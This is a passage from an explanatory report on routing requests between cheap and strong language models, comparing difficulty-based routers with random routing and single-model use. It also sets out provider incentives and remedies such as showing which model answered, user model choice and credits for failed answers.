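Low confidence also didn't show which expensive method to use. Of the problems to which the model gave a 20–40% chance of success, the direct attempt solved 22%, self-correction was the cheapest method that worked for 40%, and 24% needed one of the two team methods. None of the four methods solved the remaining 13.5%.

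### A router that follows difficulty

Wang and colleagues built a router that chooses between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.5-27B first processes each request without answering it, and a small network estimates the request's difficulty from Qwen's internal activity. Requests whose estimated difficulty exceeds a threshold go to Claude Opus 5.

Routing by predicted difficulty wasn't measurably more accurate than random routing. At $10, $20 and $40 per thousand requests, this router scored 0.1 to 0.4 points below the random router when its training data covered the same subjects, and 0.2 to 0.7 points below when it didn't. Better predictions would hardly have helped, since even routing by true difficulty made almost no difference with this pair of models.

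Replacing the weak model made far more difference. At $10 per thousand requests, a random router that paired Opus 5 with gpt-oss-20b got 57.4% right. With Gemini 3.7 Flash in place of gpt-oss-20b, it got 81.2%. Similarly, in the CASLR experiments, adding a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to a set of three smaller models raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 78.9%, while adding the older Mixtral lowered it to 63.3%.

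### Using one model for everything

If the cheap model is good enough, an operator may not need a router. In Wang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.7 Flash cost about $6 per thousand requests and Opus 5 about $139, and Opus 5 got 1.6% more of the requests right. Using Opus 5 for everything therefore costs about $133 more per thousand requests and gives about 16 more correct answers, or roughly $8 for each. If a wrong answer costs the operator and its users much less than $8, Flash alone is a reasonable choice. If it costs much more, Opus alone is. A router has to find the additional correct answers more cheaply than that. (The $8 is very approximate, because the two models' scores differed by only about 13 answers.)

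Flash alone still fails some requests that Opus would solve, so this choice reduces under-routing but doesn't eliminate it. It also works less well when the models differ more in capability. In the coding experiments described earlier, using only the small model would have lost almost all of the hard fixes.

An operator can use a single model by default and adopt a router only after tests show that it performs well enough. When Elbakoury and colleagues tried a learned router on 2,500 new maths questions, it scored 96.28%, while random mixing at the same cost scored 96.32%. In their later test with the Qwen2.5 models, no learned router met the quality requirement on the calibration data, so the system used the best single model for every request.

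### Changing what the provider gains

These remedies depend on the operator wanting to use them, and a provider that charges a flat subscription may save money by leaving hard requests with the weaker model. The simplest measure is to show which model answered, so that users who doubt an answer know whether a stronger model is still worth trying. This costs almost nothing to display, although it may lead to more retries on the expensive model, and it doesn't help users who haven't noticed an error.

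Letting users choose the model gives them more control. In the earlier example of a hard request under a subscription, the user would pick the strong model and gain 1.40 instead of losing 0.10. If the provider valued retaining the user at 0.5, its cost would rise from 0.50 to 1.00. Subscribers might also pick the strong model for easy requests because it costs them nothing extra, so the provider would probably need usage limits. Many people won't choose a model at all, as free users of ChatGPT showed before ChatGPT had a router.

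A provider could also guarantee its answers, which is one of the ways Mahmood suggests to make failure more expensive. Suppose it credits the user r for every failed answer. In the same example, the weak model costs 0.05 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time, while the strong one costs 0.6 and succeeds 60% of the time. The provider's average cost per success is then (0.05 + 0.9r)/0.1 for the weak model and (0.6 + 0.4r)/0.6 for the strong one.

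With a credit of r = 0.12, a fifth of the cost of a strong call, the cost per success is 1.58 for the weak model and 1.08 for the strong model, so the strong model is now cheaper. The credit also makes it just worthwhile for the user to wait for another attempt by the weak model, so the provider can no longer save money by letting the user give up. The provider therefore spends least by sending the request straight to the strong model, no matter how little it values keeping the user.

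The guarantee needs a reliable test of failure. If users decide which answers failed, some will claim credits for good ones, while a provider making that decision has a reason to overlook bad ones. The guarantee is therefore most practical for work with an objective test that both sides accept in advance, such as code that has to pass the user's test suite.
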